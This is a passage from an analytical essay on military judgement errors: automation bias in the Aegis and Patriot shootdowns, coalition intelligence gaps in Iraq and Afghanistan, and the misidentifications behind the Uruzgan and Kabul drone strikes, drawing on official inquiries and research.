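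The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of Rogers could show the tag "F-14" but not the altitude in real time. Operators could read the altitude on small readouts, but to tell whether it was rising or falling they had to compare readings from different moments. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing. RCA sent the Navy a written specification, and the Navy gave its comments in a single meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

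### Patriot's errors in Iraq

Patriot can automate more of an engagement than Aegis did that day. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in automatic identification mode, the computer labels each radar track friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, transponder reply and electronic emissions. In semi-automatic engagement mode, it also ranks the threats, and a person must approve each shot. In automatic engagement mode, the system fires by itself, so operators have to notice a wrong classification, work out why it is wrong and intervene before the missile launches.

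On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both its crew. The computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators believed they were under attack. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Ding quotes, they had about one minute to decide. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar's battery with a missile, without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot radars close together that followed the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like ballistic missiles. Ding links this fault to the F/A-18 but not to the other two incidents. He counts the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

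In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a track that the computer had misidentified. This is a clear example of automation bias, although a crew with a minute to act and a missile apparently on its way had little chance to find evidence that the computer was wrong.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, that training exercises had already exposed the problem, and that nobody had made sure it was permanently fixed. Pilots knew about the problem and dreaded flying where Patriots were operating because the radars often locked on to them. The board described a chain of human and technical failures and criticised the system's displays, software and operating philosophy.

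Training had not prepared the crews to catch such errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, drawing on the British inquiry and on John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, describe crews who had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares criticised the training for favouring rote drills over high-level judgement. Hawley later argued that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in effect fully automatic. But he did not put most of the blame on the crews. An Army project that set out to study operators' vigilance ended up stressing design decisions that engineers had made years earlier. The contractor, Raytheon, did most of its user testing only when the design was nearly complete and changes were difficult and expensive.

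### How the two services trained their crews

Aegis has much the same range of modes as Patriot, including one that fires without human action. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two to show that organisations can run similar machines very differently. They call the Army's approach to Patriot a bias towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis a bias towards the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because ballistic missiles leave so little time. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, and its training stressed their responsibility and the likelihood of equipment faults.

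The two services' doctrines clearly differed, but the link between this difference and the accidents is less clear. The quoted Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired. The services also had different missions, and there were too few accidents to separate the effect of doctrine from those of stress, bad displays and faulty equipment. The Navy's scepticism about machines did not necessarily make its crews slower to shoot. Under the same manual, if time is short and the transponder reply is not correct, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

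### Remedies that help with one error and worsen the other

Crews needed to know which of their system's outputs to trust. Instructors could have taught that Aegis measured altitude well and that Patriot was bad at identifying friendly aircraft. Telling crews to trust the computer more would have helped on the Vincennes, where the altitude data were right, but it would have made the Patriot crews even readier to fire. The Patriot crews would have benefited from being told to doubt the computer, but the same advice might have given the Vincennes officers another reason to believe their colleagues over what their consoles showed.

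Adding another person to the decision has a similar limit. On the Vincennes, a second officer who read the altitude from the console could have corrected the spoken reports, but a second Patriot operator looking at the same screen would have seen the same wrong classification. The Patriot crew needed a separate source, such as an air controller who knew where friendly aircraft were flying. A nearby Patriot radar would not have been a suitable source, because neighbouring radars helped to create the ghost tracks.

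More time would have helped only if the crews had used it to check their information. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited for more than a minute, which the inquiry counted in his favour. While he waited, he received reports that the aircraft was descending, and nobody compared them with the altitude shown on the consoles.

Some repairs would remove a source of error without making crews generally more or less trusting of the system. Examples are a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing, a transponder readout that follows the selected aircraft, and better equipment for recognising friendly aircraft. Ding argues that armed forces would find more of these faults if operators tried out software while engineers could still change it. His evidence is persuasive for the altitude display, which an engineer with combat experience had asked for, and for Patriot's known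 identification problems, but the ghost tracks would have been harder to foresee.

However good its display, a crew still needs a rule for what to assume about an aircraft it cannot identify. After the Vincennes incident, Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. A more lenient rule protects airliners and friendly pilots, but it gives a real attacker more time. A missed attack can also be deadly. In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers.

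## Iraq and Afghanistan: what intelligence missed about local society

The American-led forces that invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 had to understand whole societies well enough to leave working governments behind, a much broader task than an air-defence crew's job of identifying one aircraft at a time. They were good at finding enemy fighters and tracking their own units, but they knew much less about who held power in a district, which officials a ministry could not do without, or whom villagers trusted to settle land disputes. Some of this information was never collected, and some was in reports that decision-makers did not read or act on. Some of the coalition's goals may have been unachievable however much its leaders knew.

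### The invasion of Iraq and the collapse of its state

Many American units in the 2003 invasion had Blue Force Tracking, a satellite system that showed friendly forces' positions on a digital map and carried text messages between them. Tisserand (2006), in *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, drew on interviews and a survey of 539 officers to examine how the Army used this and other new equipment on the way to Baghdad. He concluded that the equipment helped commanders decide faster, coordinate their units and advance further and faster than ever before. At a bridge over the Euphrates code-named Objective Peach, Blue Force Tracking helped an American commander set up a hasty defence in time to defeat a major Iraqi counterattack.

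The digital map showed that commander, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, his own side much better than the enemy. He told the journalist David Talbot, for *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004), that he had received almost no intelligence about who was defending the bridge. Headquarters then warned him that one Iraqi brigade was coming, but three attacked. It is hard to tell how much of the invasion's speed came from the network, because the Pentagon office that promoted networked warfare sponsored Tisserand's study and the Iraqi army was in poor condition.

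Confidence in American technology also influenced the plan for the whole war. *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, the Army's official study by Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues, reports that planners deliberately kept the invasion force small because they believed new technology had put American forces a generation ahead of Iraq's and assumed that many Iraqis would welcome the troops. The force was large enough to defeat the Iraqi army but not to keep order when the state collapsed. Iraqis looted public property, and communities began to split along ethnic and religious lines. According to Army Times' *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019), the study also found that technology could not always make up for a shortage of troops, and that some units made matters worse because they did not understand Iraqi politics.

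The Army expected Iraq's bureaucracy to keep working after Saddam Hussein fell, KPBS (2008) reported. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, thought most American troops would leave within months, so he replaced the headquarters in Baghdad with a less experienced one. According to the Army's history *On Point II*, American plans in spring 2003 contained no detail about military operations after the invasion headquarters left.

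In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led occupation government, issued two orders that Rayburn and colleagues say made the situation far worse. Order 1 barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs. Many Iraqis had joined the party to advance their careers, so the order removed experienced managers and teachers along with the regime's enforcers. Order 2 disbanded the army, leaving several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. A list of party ranks could show who had held which post, but only someone who knew the institutions could work out who had believed in the party or which offices would stop functioning without these party members.

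In *Reconstructing Iraq*, an Army War College study from February 2003, Crane and Terrill warned that ethnic, tribal and religious divisions could produce a civil war once Saddam was gone, and that American troops might have to settle conflicts "that they can barely comprehend". They thought the Iraqi army needed thorough reform but might be useful as a symbol of national unity. They also listed 135 tasks for the occupation.

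Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, came to a similar view in 2016. Tony Blair, the prime minister who took Britain into the war, had told the inquiry that nobody could have known the difficulties in advance. Chilcot disagreed, saying that officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion. He called the preparations for Iraq after Saddam "wholly inadequate".

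These warnings gave leaders good reason to send more troops and to think hard before disbanding the army, but they were too general to help a battalion commander decide which sheikh to trust.

Coalition leaders also misread the violence that followed. Rayburn and colleagues describe how, until early 2006, they acted as though Sunni and Shia armed groups were fighting mainly to expel foreigners, when the groups were fighting each other for political and economic power. On that theory, it made sense to hold elections, hand security over to Iraqi forces and reduce the American presence. But Sunnis boycotted the first election, and most of them regarded the new government's forces as accomplices in sectarian killing, so a faster handover brought civil war sooner. Coalition leaders recognised the power struggle after bombers struck a mosque in Samarra in February 2006, but they kept the same plan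 because they believed that only Iraqis could understand and solve the conflict. But President George W. Bush lost faith in the plan and began to look for another.

### Three hundred raids a month

American special-operations forces had the narrower task of finding members of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and they became very good at it. When General Stanley McChrystal took command of them in 2003, raiders often sent captured papers and phones to the rear, where they could go unexamined. McChrystal brought analysts from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies to work beside the raiding teams, and linked their headquarters through a daily video conference. The teams worked in a repeating cycle in which they found a suspect, fixed his location, captured or killed him, searched whatever they had seized, and analysed it to choose the next target. A phone seized in one raid could lead them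 to another house the same night.

McChrystal told *Foreign Affairs* in 2013 that his force had carried out 18 raids in Iraq in August 2004 and 300 a month two years later. The violence got worse over those two years. It fell steeply only from the middle of 2007, by which time several other things had changed. Bush had sent about 30,000 more troops, and many units had moved from large bases into neighbourhoods. Sunni tribes and former insurgents had begun to turn against al-Qaeda in return for American protection and pay, and this movement, the Sons of Iraq, grew to about 100,000 men. In Baghdad, Sunnis and Shias had already driven each other out of many mixed districts.

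The journalist Bob Woodward argued in *The War Within* (2008) that secret operations against insurgent leaders were very possibly the biggest cause of the decline in violence. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro credited the combination of extra troops and local bargains. They used records of violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers, and found that in most areas violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq had organised than before. Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaeda in earlier years, but al-Qaeda had crushed them when too few American troops were nearby to protect them.

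The public evidence is better for the bargains than for the raids, partly because the military keeps many details of the raids secret. The raids reached 300 a month almost a year before the violence fell, which suggests that they were not enough by themselves. They may still have helped, because a sheikh could change sides more safely once al-Qaeda's local commanders were dead or in prison. The two methods needed different kinds of knowledge. A raiding team had to know where one man was sleeping, while an officer making a bargain had to know what a tribe wanted, whom it feared and who could speak for it.

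### The argument of "Fixing Intel"

Major General Michael Flynn, who had run intelligence for McChrystal's force in Iraq, became the senior intelligence officer for the allied forces in Afghanistan in June 2009. Within seven months he had published a critique of American intelligence, written with a Marine captain and a Defense Intelligence Agency official. *Fixing Intel* (Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor, 2010) called that intelligence "only marginally relevant" to the overall strategy after eight years of war.

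That strategy was counterinsurgency, which meant winning the population's support and isolating the Taliban. Yet most of the hundreds of analysts at brigade and regional headquarters studied the enemy. They drew diagrams of insurgent networks and recommended people to kill or capture, while drones searched the countryside for men burying bombs. Only a tiny fraction of the analysts studied local government, development or the population. Flynn and colleagues described intelligence officers as "ignorant of local economics and landowners, hazy about who the powerbrokers are". Officers in the field could not find out whether the desert road they planned to pave was the busiest one, or whether a contractor had built the irrigation system they had paid for.

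Headquarters had concentrated on bombers because bombs were killing soldiers. Flynn and colleagues accepted that finding insurgent leaders was necessary, but thought that doing only this would endanger more troops in the long run. Killing insurgents usually made more enemies, especially in communities with a tradition of revenge. Residents who chose to cooperate were also far better than outsiders at spotting bombs. National Intelligence University's *Fight Intelligence Failures* (2024) traces the same habit back to Vietnam, where American leaders prioritized intelligence on the enemy's capabilities over the views of local people.

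Patrols, aid teams and civil affairs officers had recorded much of the missing information in terabytes of reports, but most of these stayed on local hard drives, in obscure web folders or on one of the coalition's many separate networks. When the White House ordered a study of the most important districts, analysts could barely find enough material for a rudimentary assessment. Some battalion intelligence officers said they learned more from American newspapers than from their own regional command's summaries.

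Flynn and colleagues' main example of better intelligence work came from Nawa, a district of 70,000 farmers in Helmand province. In June 2009 the few foreign troops there could not go a kilometre from their base without coming under fire, and farmers would not look at them or talk to them. On 2 July, 800 Marines arrived and spread out among the villages. Their intelligence officers sent analysts to the companies instead of keeping them at headquarters. There was no data network, so each analyst read out the day's findings over the radio every night, and the deputy intelligence officer typed them up and replied with new questions. The questions were at first about roads, wells and markets, and later about local disputes and what people thought of the insurgents.

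The Marines learned that village elders resented the Taliban for taking authority from them and giving it to young fighters and mullahs, but were too frightened to object. So the battalion commander travelled with the district governor, paid for projects that addressed complaints residents had raised in a survey, and helped the governor persuade the elders to revive a traditional council. Five months after the Marines landed, bomb incidents had fallen by 90%.

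The Nawa case shows how a unit can learn about a district and use what it learns. It is weaker evidence that the intelligence caused the improvement, because the Marines also brought many troops. Nawa had one Marine, Afghan soldier or policeman for every 50 residents, and Flynn and colleagues acknowledged that this and a charismatic governor were vital. They had also picked Nawa because it was a success, and they called its progress fragile. News of that progress had reached headquarters through the American press, and one of the three had to fly to Nawa to get the full story.

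They proposed that some analysts should travel between units as journalists do, collect what people in the field already knew, and write about whole districts instead of specialising in topics such as drugs or insurgent networks. New regional information centres would share the results. NSI's *PAKAF Rich Contextual Understanding of COIN* describes a project to assist such work from the United States. It gives the plan some support, because analysts at home could wait weeks or months for data and centres in Afghanistan were better placed to follow the fighting.

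In *Looking for Intel? . . . or Looking for Answers?* (2012), Leo Blanken and Justin Overbaugh doubted the plan, arguing that it would give intelligence staff many new subjects to cover while removing parts of the hierarchy that organised their work. They thought this suited neither the traditional role of military intelligence nor the people the military had. An officer trained to locate an enemy unit, for example, does not necessarily know how to study a land market.

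### Social scientists in uniform

The Army had already tried to bring in people who understood local society. In 2007 its Human Terrain System began attaching small teams to brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq. The teams included social scientists, ideally anthropologists, who interviewed residents and advised commanders on local politics, customs and grievances. The Army hoped this advice would help commanders solve more problems without force.

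The programme grew from five teams to more than twenty before it had found enough suitable people. Few of the recruits spoke the local languages or had studied the country they went to. Tom Vanden Brook of *USA Today*, who reported on the programme for several years, described Army investigations into padded time sheets and sexual harassment. Three of its social scientists died as a result of attacks in 2008. The Army closed the programme in 2014, after spending more than $700 million on it.

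Many anthropologists objected to the idea itself. The executive board of the American Anthropological Association opposed the programme in 2007, arguing that people could not freely consent to an interview with someone who arrived with armed soldiers, and that their answers might help the military choose targets. Defenders said the teams' work was not for targeting, but a researcher who gives a report to a brigade has little control over who uses it later.

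Most of the evidence that the teams were useful is commanders' opinion. In 2007 Colonel Martin Schweitzer told the *New York Times* that his brigade's combat operations in eastern Afghanistan had fallen by 60% since its team arrived. He had no similar brigade without a team for comparison, and fighting can fall for many reasons. *Human Terrain Teams*, a 2013 National Defense University study by Christopher Lamb and colleagues, found that most commanders valued their teams but that the teams' performance varied widely and the programme was badly managed.

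The programme's problems reflect hurried recruitment more than the value of knowing a district. After the programme closed, *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), still recommended that the Pentagon develop and keep analysts with this kind of expertise.

### Connable's case against adding up the numbers

Some officers tried to learn more about particular districts while their headquarters tried to measure the whole war. According to CNA, an American research organisation, assessors in Iraq and Afghanistan first relied on numerical measures of what units did and what effect it had. They had the same frustrations as their predecessors in Vietnam, where the Hamlet Evaluation System had reduced each hamlet to a letter grade.

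Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine officer, thought the method of assessment was at fault, not just its execution. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises the argument of his 2012 book, *Embracing the Fog of War*. Counterinsurgency is decentralised, with each unit adapting to its own area, but assessment was centralised and favoured whatever was easy to count. Headquarters had to decide which variables mattered, get accurate and consistent figures for them from hundreds of places, and then interpret the combined figures. Connable found serious problems at each step in both Vietnam and Afghanistan.

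Even accurate figures can be misread. Suppose roadside bombings rise from 10 to 20 a month in one district because the insurgents are losing and desperate. In a second district they fall from 20 to 10 because the insurgents have taken over and government patrols no longer go there. A headquarters that adds the two together will see no change. If it looks at them separately but treats fewer bombings as progress, it will misjudge both districts. The reviewer makes a similar point about two hamlets with identical figures, and warns that soldiers may work to improve the figures instead of security.

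Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a summary of Connable's book, calls his alternative "contextual assessment". Battalions would write narrative accounts of their own areas, using numbers where they meant something locally. Each higher headquarters would add its own assessment and pass the originals up with it, so that a reader in Washington could check a general claim against the reports behind it. According to Small Wars Journal, some of the doctrine the Pentagon published after Connable finished writing in 2011 addressed his criticisms, and the allied command in Afghanistan also overhauled its assessments.

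Narrative reports have weaknesses too. Advisers in Vietnam wrote long ones that few commanders read. A battalion commander who describes his own area is also judging his own performance, and districts are hard to compare when their reports cover different subjects. Connable's approach would make mistakes easier to trace, but it would take more of senior officers' time, and busy headquarters staff might still reduce the reports to a coloured chart.

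### What researchers learned from the same kind of data

Other researchers learned a lot from data on these wars by asking narrower questions. The economist Eli Berman, the former Special Forces officer Joseph Felter and the political scientist Jacob Shapiro brought much of this work together in *Small Wars, Big Data* (2018). Their theory starts from the fact that insurgents hide among civilians. A strong army can usually defeat insurgents it can find, so its success depends heavily on whether residents tell it where the insurgents are.

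Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) turned this into a model in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* In simplified form, let g be the value of the services residents expect if the government controls their area, v the harm that insurgents do to them, and n the strength of their preference for insurgent rule. Residents share information when:

g + v > n

On this view, a clinic can reduce violence even if nobody is grateful for it, as long as residents expect to lose it if the government loses control. Insurgents also have a reason to limit the harm they do, because too much will drive residents to inform on them.

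The researchers tested the model with records of attacks and reconstruction spending in Iraqi districts. As with the bombing in Vietnam, comparing places would be misleading because commanders spent most where they expected trouble, so the researchers looked at how attacks in the same district changed when spending changed. More spending on local services was followed by less violence, especially when the projects were small and after 2007, when more American troops were living near the people they were meant to protect.

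Using weekly records of civilian deaths in Iraq, Luke Condra and Shapiro (2012) found in *Who Takes the Blame?* that insurgent attacks in a district tended to rise after coalition forces killed civilians there and to fall after insurgents did, as one would expect if residents punish the side responsible by giving or withholding information. In a 2010 study, Condra, Felter, Radha Iyengar and Shapiro found a slower and longer-lasting effect in Afghanistan, which they thought fitted revenge and recruitment better than a change in how much information residents shared. They estimated that in an average district, a typical incident in which allied forces caused two civilian casualties led to about six more attacks over the next six weeks. Commanders therefore had a military as well as a moral reason to avoid mistakes like the 2010 air strike in Uruzgan.

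*Do Working Men Rebel?*, by Berman, Felter, Shapiro and Michael Callen (2011), found that places with higher unemployment in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines tended to have fewer attacks on government forces. Many officers had expected job creation to reduce attacks, because they believed that unemployed young men joined insurgencies for the money. Mobile phones helped insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs, but they also helped informers, and it was unclear which effect was larger. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann (2015) found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell when phone coverage expanded.

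These results contradict any general claim that numbers are useless in counterinsurgency. A commander could have used them to choose small projects over large ones, or to decide how much risk to civilians a strike was worth. The results do not refute Connable, because the researchers asked what happened after a particular kind of event, compared each place with itself over time, and did not try to grade the whole war. The difference between Iraq and Afghanistan in the effect of civilian deaths supports his view that the same figure can mean different things in different places.

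Nobody assigned aid or phone masts to districts at random, so some hidden difference between districts may explain part of the studies' results. Most of the studies measure attacks, which can also fall because insurgents have won control. The records can also be poor. SIGAR found gaps, omissions and duplicates in the data on the Army's emergency aid fund in Afghanistan. The Marines in Nawa could not have learned from an average across many districts that the elders there resented the Taliban.

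### Missing knowledge, ignored knowledge and unworkable goals

SIGAR published its review in August 2021, the month the Taliban retook Kabul. The review drew on 13 years of oversight and more than 760 interviews, and found that American officials rarely had "even a mediocre understanding" of the country they were spending $145 billion to rebuild. Its examples show that the reasons for this, and the possible remedies, differed from case to case.

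In many villages, officials lacked information about local society. They paid for projects without knowing that these favoured one local leader over another, and the losing side sometimes allied itself with the insurgents. Private guards hired to protect American projects gave insurgents part of their pay in return for not being attacked, so the United States was in effect funding both sides. Fighting kept officials from visiting many places and made them dependent on local partners, some of whom misled them. Knowledge was easily lost because most staff left within a year. Sopko (2020), the inspector general at the time, told Congress that new arrivals knew little or nothing about what their predecessors had done or what had worked.

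More collection and longer tours would have helped, but perhaps not enough. A member of McChrystal's assessment team told SIGAR that counterinsurgency required "a level of local knowledge that I don't have about my own hometown". Collectors also needed to know what to look for. In 2011, after almost a decade of war, the Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon still had no comprehensive list of the intelligence it needed for counterinsurgency, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

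In other cases, the information was available and officials did not use it. Some American-funded schools in the mountains had heavy roofs that could only be installed by crane, and cranes could not reach the sites. A lighter design could not bear the weight of the snow. Planners put other schools on steep slopes or in riverbeds, which they could have avoided by looking at a topographic map or an aerial photograph. SIGAR wrote that many mistakes came from "willful disregard" of information that may have been available, since some officials meant to replace Afghan institutions and saw little need to understand them. One former senior aid official said, "We wanted to give them something they had never had before."

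The effort to build courts began with the same attitude, but better information would probably not have made it succeed. Between 2003 and 2015 the United States spent more than $1 billion on the rule of law in Afghanistan, about 90% on a formal legal system. Afghans had always settled an estimated 80% to 90% of civil disputes informally, through community procedures that were faster and more familiar. In Marjah, a part of Helmand that American and Afghan troops cleared in 2010, formal judicial officials heard five cases in their first year. The Taliban offered their own version of traditional justice and gained some legitimacy from it.

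Legal experts had pointed out the problem by 2007, and by 2009 the State Department was calling traditional dispute resolution a "pillar" of the effort, yet it received only a fraction of the money. Barnett Rubin, a former State Department adviser, told SIGAR that competing with the Taliban's courts "would have meant allowing sharia", or Islamic law, and that American politics ruled this out. A perfect survey of how Afghans settled disputes would have shown officials what people wanted without making Washington willing to fund it.

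Blanken and Overbaugh's deeper objection to "Fixing Intel" was that intelligence could not supply the right answers because political leaders had not clearly defined what they were trying to achieve. According to SIGAR, the American goal grew from destroying al-Qaeda to defeating the Taliban, and then to overcoming corrupt Afghan officials as well. Each goal made different facts important. A warlord with good informants was an asset to an officer hunting al-Qaeda but an obstacle to one trying to build an honest government. An analyst could describe him accurately and still be unable to say whether the United States should support him.

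Flynn and colleagues' partial answer was that commanders must set the questions. The battalion commander in Nawa did this. He had decided to strengthen the elders and the district governor against the Taliban, so his analysts knew what to look for. But he could set the aim only for his own district. He could not decide how long the United States would stay, or whether the Kabul government deserved the trust he was asking farmers to place in it.

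## Strikes on civilians after hours of drone surveillance: Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021

American forces in Afghanistan used drones to film people continuously for hours, but often did not understand those people's habits. Crews and analysts watched civilians for about four hours in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, and for about eight hours in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Both times they mistook the civilians for attackers, and American missiles killed many of them. Unlike the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries, who had a few minutes at most, these observers had time to check what they saw and colleagues who could check it with them.

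### The convoy in Uruzgan

At about 3 a.m., American special forces and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village where they expected to find a Taliban bomb factory. The village was deserted, and they intercepted radio calls telling insurgents to prepare for an attack. The crew of an American gunship then spotted vehicles coming towards them. Afghan soldiers told the Americans that nobody drove down from there at night with lights on. Holder explains in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* that the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and that they were travelling together in the dark for safety.

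A Predator drone followed the vehicles. Its crew sat in Nevada, while video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same footage and typed comments to the crew. The pilot spoke by radio to an air controller in Khod, who advised the ground commander. The lead screener, whom the Los Angeles Times (2011) identified as a civilian contractor, had no direct link to the controller. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), the geographer Derek Gregory used the Army's investigation to reconstruct the messages.

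| Local time | What the screeners typed | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A man in the pickup has a possible weapon | "Possible rifle" |
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two children, near an SUV | "Two possible children" |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | Possible use of human shields, after the crew thought they saw a scuffle at the pickup |
| 7:10 | The vehicles are too far from the troops to be outflanking them | Nothing |
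| 7:38–7:40 | 21 military-age males, no women and two possible children, later revised to one adolescent | The same, adding that the children looked like early teenagers |

Until 5:34 the crew called the passengers "individuals" or "guys". After the first report of a weapon, they routinely called them "MAMs", for military-age males. They took cold patches on the passengers' chests as a sign of weapons under their clothes, and a warm patch in a truck as a pile of guns. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the sensor operator, who ran the camera, took that as another sign that they were Taliban. When they later got out without rifles, he supposed they had left the rifles in the vehicles.

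The crew were much harder to convince about children. The sensor operator doubted that families would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. He later told investigators that he said "possible" whenever the crew were unsure of a screener's report. By 7:40 the two children were being described as one adolescent, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous".

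Shortly before 7 a.m. two American jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were fleeing or trying to outflank his troops. The screener thought they were too far away to outflank anyone, but the pilot never passed this on. The pilot later said that assuming an attack was "the most conservative call" because it protected the soldiers on the ground. According to transcript extracts published by the anti-war campaigner David Swanson, the pilot did at one point consider that these might be local people trying to get away, but he added, "I don't think so."

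Other messages also changed as they were passed on. The ground commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, but their crews understood that troops were already in a fight. At the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, the officer on the night shift had been in the post for three weeks. He made no log entries for two hours and did not wake any of his superiors.

At 8:46 two helicopters destroyed the three vehicles, which were by then 21 kilometres from Khod. The survivors did not run, which puzzled the drone crew, and within six minutes someone reported seeing women. Nobody found any weapons. The military counted up to 16 dead, and survivors said 23.

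Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army investigation, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed ineffective command posts, the ground commander's decision and loosely defined terms. General McChrystal, then the allied commander in Afghanistan, punished six officers. A second inquiry, by the Air Force, concluded that McHale had overstated the crew's role. Holder cautions that the transcript contains everything the crew said and heard but only fragments of what anyone else did, so a reader can easily come away thinking that a few callous people in Nevada caused the strike by themselves.

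### The white Corolla in Kabul

In August 2021, during the American evacuation from Kabul airport, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 100 Afghans. American forces carried out the drone strike three days later. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats in the day and a half before the strike, and that many of them mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there, and its occupants collected a bag.

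The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for an American food-aid group. The *New York Times* later found that he had spent the day picking up a laptop from his boss's home, driving colleagues and filling containers with water for his family. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, reports that analysts thought a package contained explosives because of its size and how carefully he loaded it, and thought he took a winding route to avoid cameras. One official thought a man who shut a gate behind the car was probably part of the plot.

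Ahmadi reached his family's courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and a missile hit the car at 4:53. Analysts had watched the car for eight hours, but they had watched the courtyard, where the children were, for only two minutes. The missile killed ten people, including seven children. New intelligence had just suggested that the airport attack would not come until the next day, but officers were afraid of losing the car.

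The strike team then took a large fireball as proof that the car had held explosives. Investigators later decided that a propane tank had most likely caused it. Within three hours of the strike, analysts going through the video frame by frame had concluded that at least three children were dead. But three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after the *Times* published its findings.

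The warning about a white Toyota may well have been accurate. The next day, someone fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the compound, and *Times* journalists identified the launch vehicle as another white Toyota.

### What the inspector general found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people and reviewed the data the strike team had used. He found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. A bomber had used a computer bag at the airport on 26 August, so analysts noticed when Ahmadi collected one in his car. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Said thought the intelligence had probably been sound, and that the error was in linking it to a particular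 house and car.

The teams operating the drones could add context only through a text chat, much like the screeners in Uruzgan. The strike team's video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed. Said called the child's presence "100% not obvious" and noted that he had had weeks to look for it. CIA drone footage also showed children just before impact, Khan reports, but the pages of Central Command's investigation that the *Times* obtained do not mention this.

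Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) reports that he also did not find that officials had twisted information afterwards. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he considered the team's conclusions wrong but "not unreasonable" given what they had, and described the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He left discipline to the commanders, who recommended none. Human Rights Watch (2021) disputed the legal finding, saying that press investigations gave compelling evidence that the team had not taken all feasible precautions. Said's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how he reached his view.

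### Why hours of video added so little

Both errors began with a suspicion that was reasonable at the time. In Uruzgan it came from the radio calls and the time of day, and in Kabul from the compound and the model of car, a Toyota Corolla. Observers then used that suspicion to interpret images that were too blurred or too ordinary to confirm or refute it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are very common in Kabul and that people fill water bottles because water is scarce.

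Each interpretation then became evidence for the next. By 7:24, a member of the Predator crew was treating the "possible rifle" of 5:34 as a fact, saying, "At least we know these guys have weapons." The crew gave little weight to evidence against the suspicion. If seeing a rifle makes an attack more likely, a long look that finds none must make it at least slightly less likely, but the crew treated hidden weapons and visible ones as equally threatening.

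Agreement made people even more certain. The pilot remarked that he would make a radio call, look at the chat and find that the screeners had written the same thing. But the screeners were watching the same video and exchanging messages with his crew. They were right about the children at first, and about the vehicles' direction, but they too reported weapons that did not exist and missed the women.

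A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such agreement can be worth. Suppose that one in every 100 cars matching a description carries a bomb, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each new observation multiplies the odds by:

P(observation | bomb) / P(observation | no bomb)

If a bomber's actions always look suspicious to the analysts, and an innocent driver's look suspicious half the time, each suspicious action doubles the odds of a bomb. Ten independent ones multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the chance of a bomb from 1% to 91%.

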